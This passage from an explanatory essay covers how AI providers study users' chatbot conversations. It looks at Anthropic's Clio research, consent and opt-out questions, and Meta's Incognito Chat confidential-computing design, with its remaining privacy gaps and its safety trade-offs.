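These studies intrude on users much less than Project Lily does. Dana would probably rather have a program count her question among hundreds of others than have a contractor read it. If the research leads Anthropic to make Claude less likely to confirm a delusion, users benefit directly. Public datasets are a poor substitute for providers' own logs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and that repeated templates made up 39% of WildChat-4.8M.

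Anthropic tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research. But to check Clio's summaries, Tamkin and colleagues had people read 200 conversations, half of them chosen at random from ordinary users. The check was sensible and involved very few conversations, but Anthropic's notice to users should mention it.

Consent is a bigger weakness. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which allows it to analyse "aggregated and anonymized" interactions. But the chats are not anonymous when the analysis begins, and few people reading that phrase would imagine software rating how vulnerable they seemed. Facebook relied on similar consent for an experiment published in 2014, in which it changed the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds. The journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern. The chatbot studies described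 here are much less risky because they only observe people, but users know just as little about them.

European law doesn't necessarily require consent for this research. A company needs a legal basis for turning personal chats into anonymous totals, but the GDPR generally treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the chats, if there are safeguards. People can still object, but in practice they have to know that a study exists.

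Companies often review their own studies, because the Common Rule mainly covers research with federal funding. Microsoft's internal ethics, privacy and compliance reviewers approved the Copilot study. Harvard's ethics board approved OpenAI's study, which a Harvard economist co-wrote. While developing Clio, Anthropic consulted civil society groups, which had no veto, and made some changes in response.

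A company can also relax limits it set for itself. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of geographical analysis as one of its protections against misuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude use by country and region. Those totals may be harmless, but users had no say in the change.

The company also decides what to study and publish. OpenAI presents the growth that Chatterji and colleagues found as support for its belief that access to AI should be "a basic right". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Sharma and colleagues' unflattering results. But outsiders can't find out which studies a company dropped, and without access to the chats, they can't check whether the labels are right.

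### Outside researchers and a research opt-out

Anthropic has started to let outside researchers choose what to study in its users' conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only Clio's summaries and totals. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy and for anything that compromised user privacy, revealed confidential information or helped people break its rules, but it could not block a result for being embarrassing. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the groups of conversations in each study, and published the data the researchers received.

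The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. This contrast is a good reason to let outsiders ask questions, but Anthropic chose the three groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also paid for the analysis and made the final decision on what data to share. Lawmakers could take the choice of researchers away from providers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest social networks.

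Nobody can compare a summary with the original chat, which is still a problem for outside researchers. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading groups. It also warns that Clio's descriptions tend to "assume the worst", so a correct answer given without caveats may appear as "overconfidence". Providers could ask some users to let outside researchers read their chats and compare them with Clio's labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study of donated chats from four countries, does part of this. Participants can withdraw, and academics can apply for access to part of the data under an agreement that bans re-identification.

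An outside ethics board could give yearly approval for routine counts of conversation topics and separately review studies of crises, children or mental illness. It could also decide when a provider should ask users for consent before studying their conversations. Anthropic already asks people to join its interview studies, in which it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

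Providers could also let users opt out of research. In the pilot, Anthropic used coding sessions only from users who allowed training on their data, but it describes no such limit for ordinary Claude chats. A separate research setting would be better than extending the training setting to cover research, because someone may want their chats used in a study of delusions but not to train a commercial model. Safety monitoring could continue for users who opt out.

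The main objection to letting users opt out is that those with the most sensitive chats might be the ones who do, making harm look rarer than it is. Suppose 10% of users opted out, and they chatted as often as other users, but their chats were three times as likely to contain a severe distortion. If the true rate across all users was 0.076%, a study of the remaining users would find about 0.063%. That error is tolerable, and providers could publish the opt-out rate so that readers could allow for it.

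## Chats the provider cannot read: Meta's WhatsApp mode

Users who opt out must trust the provider to keep its word, because it can still read their chats. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for its chatbot Meta AI that is meant to remove the need for this trust. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". It says other companies' incognito modes still let the provider see the questions and answers.

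The mode works in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. It handles only text for now, and users have to confirm their age because Meta bans under-13s (Chan, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, 2026). A session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone, and the messages disappear by default. Meta was still rolling the mode out in August (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026). The mode is a big departure for Meta, which in most countries uses people's ordinary chats with Meta AI to personalise ads.

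### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects a message on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt the message before a model can answer it, so whoever runs the server can copy it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing data inside hardware designed so that the machine's operator cannot read the data. The processor encrypts an isolated program's memory with a key that never leaves the processor.

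Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system Meta first built to summarise WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the steps. If Dana Whitlock asked about her blackouts in this mode, they would go roughly like this:

1. Dana's phone gets an anonymous token from Meta. The token proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is.
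2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes Dana's IP address. Meta's system picks a protected machine without knowing who will use it, so a rogue employee can't easily steer her to a rigged one.
3. The machine sends proof of the software it is running. Its AMD processor has computed a fingerprint of that software, a code that changes if anybody alters the program. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key unique to the chip. The proof also includes a random number from Dana's phone, which shows that it is new.
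4. The phone checks AMD's signature. It also checks that Meta has entered the same fingerprint in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone refuses to connect. This step is known as remote attestation.
5. The phone and the machine agree on an encryption key that only they hold. The phone encrypts the question, the model answers it inside the protected hardware, and the reply comes back encrypted.

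The machine stores nothing afterwards. It doesn't even remember Dana's previous message, so her phone sends the whole conversation again with each new question.

### What Meta can still see

WhatsApp can see that an account has used the mode, according to WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. Some features of Private Processing connect the phone directly to the chosen machine after the first step, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. The machines also send figures such as processor load to Meta, along with log entries that match a pre-approved list.

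Web search, which is on by default, exposes more. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query based on the conversation. The query leaves the protected hardware as readable text and goes to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, and it allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long.

Those limits might not protect Dana. The query "Harlow Creek school bus driver blackouts licence rules" is only 54 characters long, and the town has one school bus. Meta says the model puts as little as possible into each query, and users can turn search off. They can also view the queries, but apparently only when the answer appears, after the search engine has received them.

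### What users have to trust

Two security firms examined Private Processing in 2025, before Incognito Chat existed. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 problems after 115 person-days reviewing the message summaries. One problem would have let Meta give users rigged encryption keys. Meta fixed that problem and 15 others.

The second firm found 28 issues, eight of them severe, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In one, the machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into a machine once reuse its proof indefinitely. Before launch, Meta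 fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor.

These mistakes were in the details rather than the basic idea, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to repeat them. The audits are good evidence that Meta took the work seriously, but weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, which added open-ended conversation to a system the auditors had examined for narrower tasks.

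Users also have to trust the chip makers, because Meta does not try to prevent attacks in which its hardware suppliers collude. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from AMD processors with outdated firmware and published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's protected hardware. Bakos Lang and colleagues thought physical attacks on Meta's machines improbable because they require custom tools, rare skills and access to the building. The need for access is an obstacle for outsiders but not for Meta, which owns the building.

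Users also have to trust the published code. Meta promises to let eligible researchers inspect the programs, but it keeps the model and its standing instructions private, so researchers can't fully check how Meta has told the chatbot to behave. They also need to be able to rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint, which Trail of Bits found was still difficult.

The public log may not have worked properly either. Each section has a number that is supposed to rise with every new entry, and Meta plans weekly releases for some of the software. But when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections in May 2026, 30 were still at their starting number and 10 had not been set up, according to TechRepublic. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could have detected a change, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.

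WhatsApp's own app carries out the checks, and its source code is not public. If Meta released a version that copied Dana's question before encrypting it, the protected hardware would not keep it private. Researchers might discover this by reverse-engineering the app, but that is slow. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who advised on Private Processing, told WIRED he was confident that the system "will do the job". That seems a fair judgement of the design, but users still have to trust Meta to some extent.

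### Sealed Mode, temporary chats and models on a phone

Two months before the launch, Christakis had proposed a "Sealed Mode", in which the system's design, rather than the provider's promise, keeps chats confidential. He regards Meta's mode as the first mass-market example. He also argues that design must work with policy, meaning laws, contracts and management decisions. For example, once a search query leaves the protected hardware, only Meta's rules and the law limit its use.

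Ordinary temporary chats depend on a promise, since the provider usually keeps a readable copy for a while.

A model that runs on the user's device needs no relay, remote attestation or public log, because the question never leaves the device. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told WIRED that this would be best for privacy, but that the most useful models need more computing power than a phone has. He described Incognito Chat as "running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode".

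| | Ordinary temporary chat | Sealed Mode, as in Incognito Chat | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider train on the chat? | It promises not to | No, apart from any search queries | No |
| Can its staff read the chat? | Yes, for example after a safety flag | No, apart from any search queries | No |
| Can a court get the chat from the provider? | Yes, while a copy exists | No, though it might get account records or search queries | No |
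| Can a breach at the provider expose it? | Yes, while a copy exists | Only if attackers defeat the protection during a chat, or get search queries | No |
| Can someone holding the phone read it? | During the session, or from a screenshot | During the session, or from a screenshot | Yes, if the app keeps a history |

In a lawsuit like the New York Times case, Meta would have no stored conversations to hand over, just as OpenAI had none from its "zero data retention" customers.

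A government could instead try to make Meta build a backdoor. If Meta put it in the server software, and the log works, phones would connect only if the new version appeared in the log, where researchers could find it. A change to the app would be harder for outsiders to detect. None of these designs would have helped Heppner, because the FBI found his chats in his own home.

### When a user is in danger

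A provider that can't read chats can't notice that a user is planning violence. OpenAI could read what the Florida man typed, so it could warn the FBI that he planned to murder his former girlfriend. If he had used Incognito Chat, Meta would have known only that his account had opened it.

Meta also can't study harm in these chats. Anthropic's study of chats that could distort users' beliefs depended on searching real conversations. If an update made Meta AI more likely to encourage delusions in Incognito Chat, Meta might not find out.

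Families and courts would lose evidence too. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that people should be able to ask an AI personal questions privately, but that the mode risks leaving nobody accountable for the AI's answers. Adam Raine's parents could read his chats because they were still on his phone. At 16, he would have been old enough to use Incognito Chat, where the messages would by default have disappeared when he locked the phone. The design protects users' privacy, but Meta also has a financial interest in it because it destroys evidence that users or their families could use to sue the company.

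Governments and technology companies have argued for decades about whether encrypted messaging hides crime. Christakis points out that a chatbot's provider is itself a party to the conversation. If one WhatsApp user threatens another, the recipient can keep the message and show it to the police. In Incognito Chat, the recipient is Meta's own product, and its replies may have caused the harm.

Meta runs safety checks inside the protected hardware. Chan reports that Cathcart said the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop responding. It will also err on the side of refusing requests that might be harmful or illegal. The system can use classifiers to sort what users write, but Meta can't see the results. The company also hides how much data goes to the classifiers, because the amount might reveal something about the results.

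These checks may stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, but they can't pass an ambiguous message to a human reviewer, call an ambulance or warn an intended victim. The machine doesn't retain conversations, so it can't detect that someone has asked about the same person every night for a month. Silence is a poor response to a suicidal user, who may have chosen the mode because they had nobody else to tell. Meta can't see the results of the checks, so it can't count how often they fail.

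Meta could learn more without reading chats that users haven't shared. It could test the chatbot on invented conversations or ask volunteers to donate real ones. The protected hardware could also report daily totals of how often each check stopped a conversation, with random noise added to protect individuals. A sudden rise after an update would alert Meta to a problem but wouldn't identify the users who needed help.

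More drastically, the hardware could send a chat to human reviewers when a classifier detected danger. That might save some lives, but Meta could no longer promise that nobody else can read the chats. As with OpenAI's reports to the police, false alarms could expose many people who had threatened nobody. People with something frightening to confess would also have a reason to avoid the chatbot.

Unmonitored chats may also help people in danger. The EFF lists how to escape an abusive relationship among its examples of sensitive prompts, and someone whose partner checks their phone may feel safe asking that only in a chat that disappears. Nobody has measured how many people would ask for help only in such a chat, or how many dangers monitoring would have caught, so the two can't be compared precisely.

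It seems reasonable to offer the mode to adults anyway, because a determined attacker can already run a model on a private computer with no provider watching. Teenagers are a harder case, and Meta could keep them out of the mode until it has better evidence about how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### Chats that nobody can recover

If nobody else holds a log, its user can lose it for good. A professor who worked in Incognito Chat as Bucher did in ChatGPT would lose each conversation when they locked their phone, and no support agent or access request could recover it. A minister who used Incognito Chat would have no prompts to release. TechRepublic notes that Meta's announcement does not mention legal holds, which companies use to preserve evidence, and advises businesses to get written answers before they allow sensitive use.

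Cathcart told WIRED that WhatsApp may develop a way for people to keep some or all of these chats within Private Processing. Meta would then have to decide who could unlock the saved history. If only the user had the key, losing it would mean losing every saved chat. If Meta could replace a lost key, a court might order it to, or a thief might trick it into doing so.
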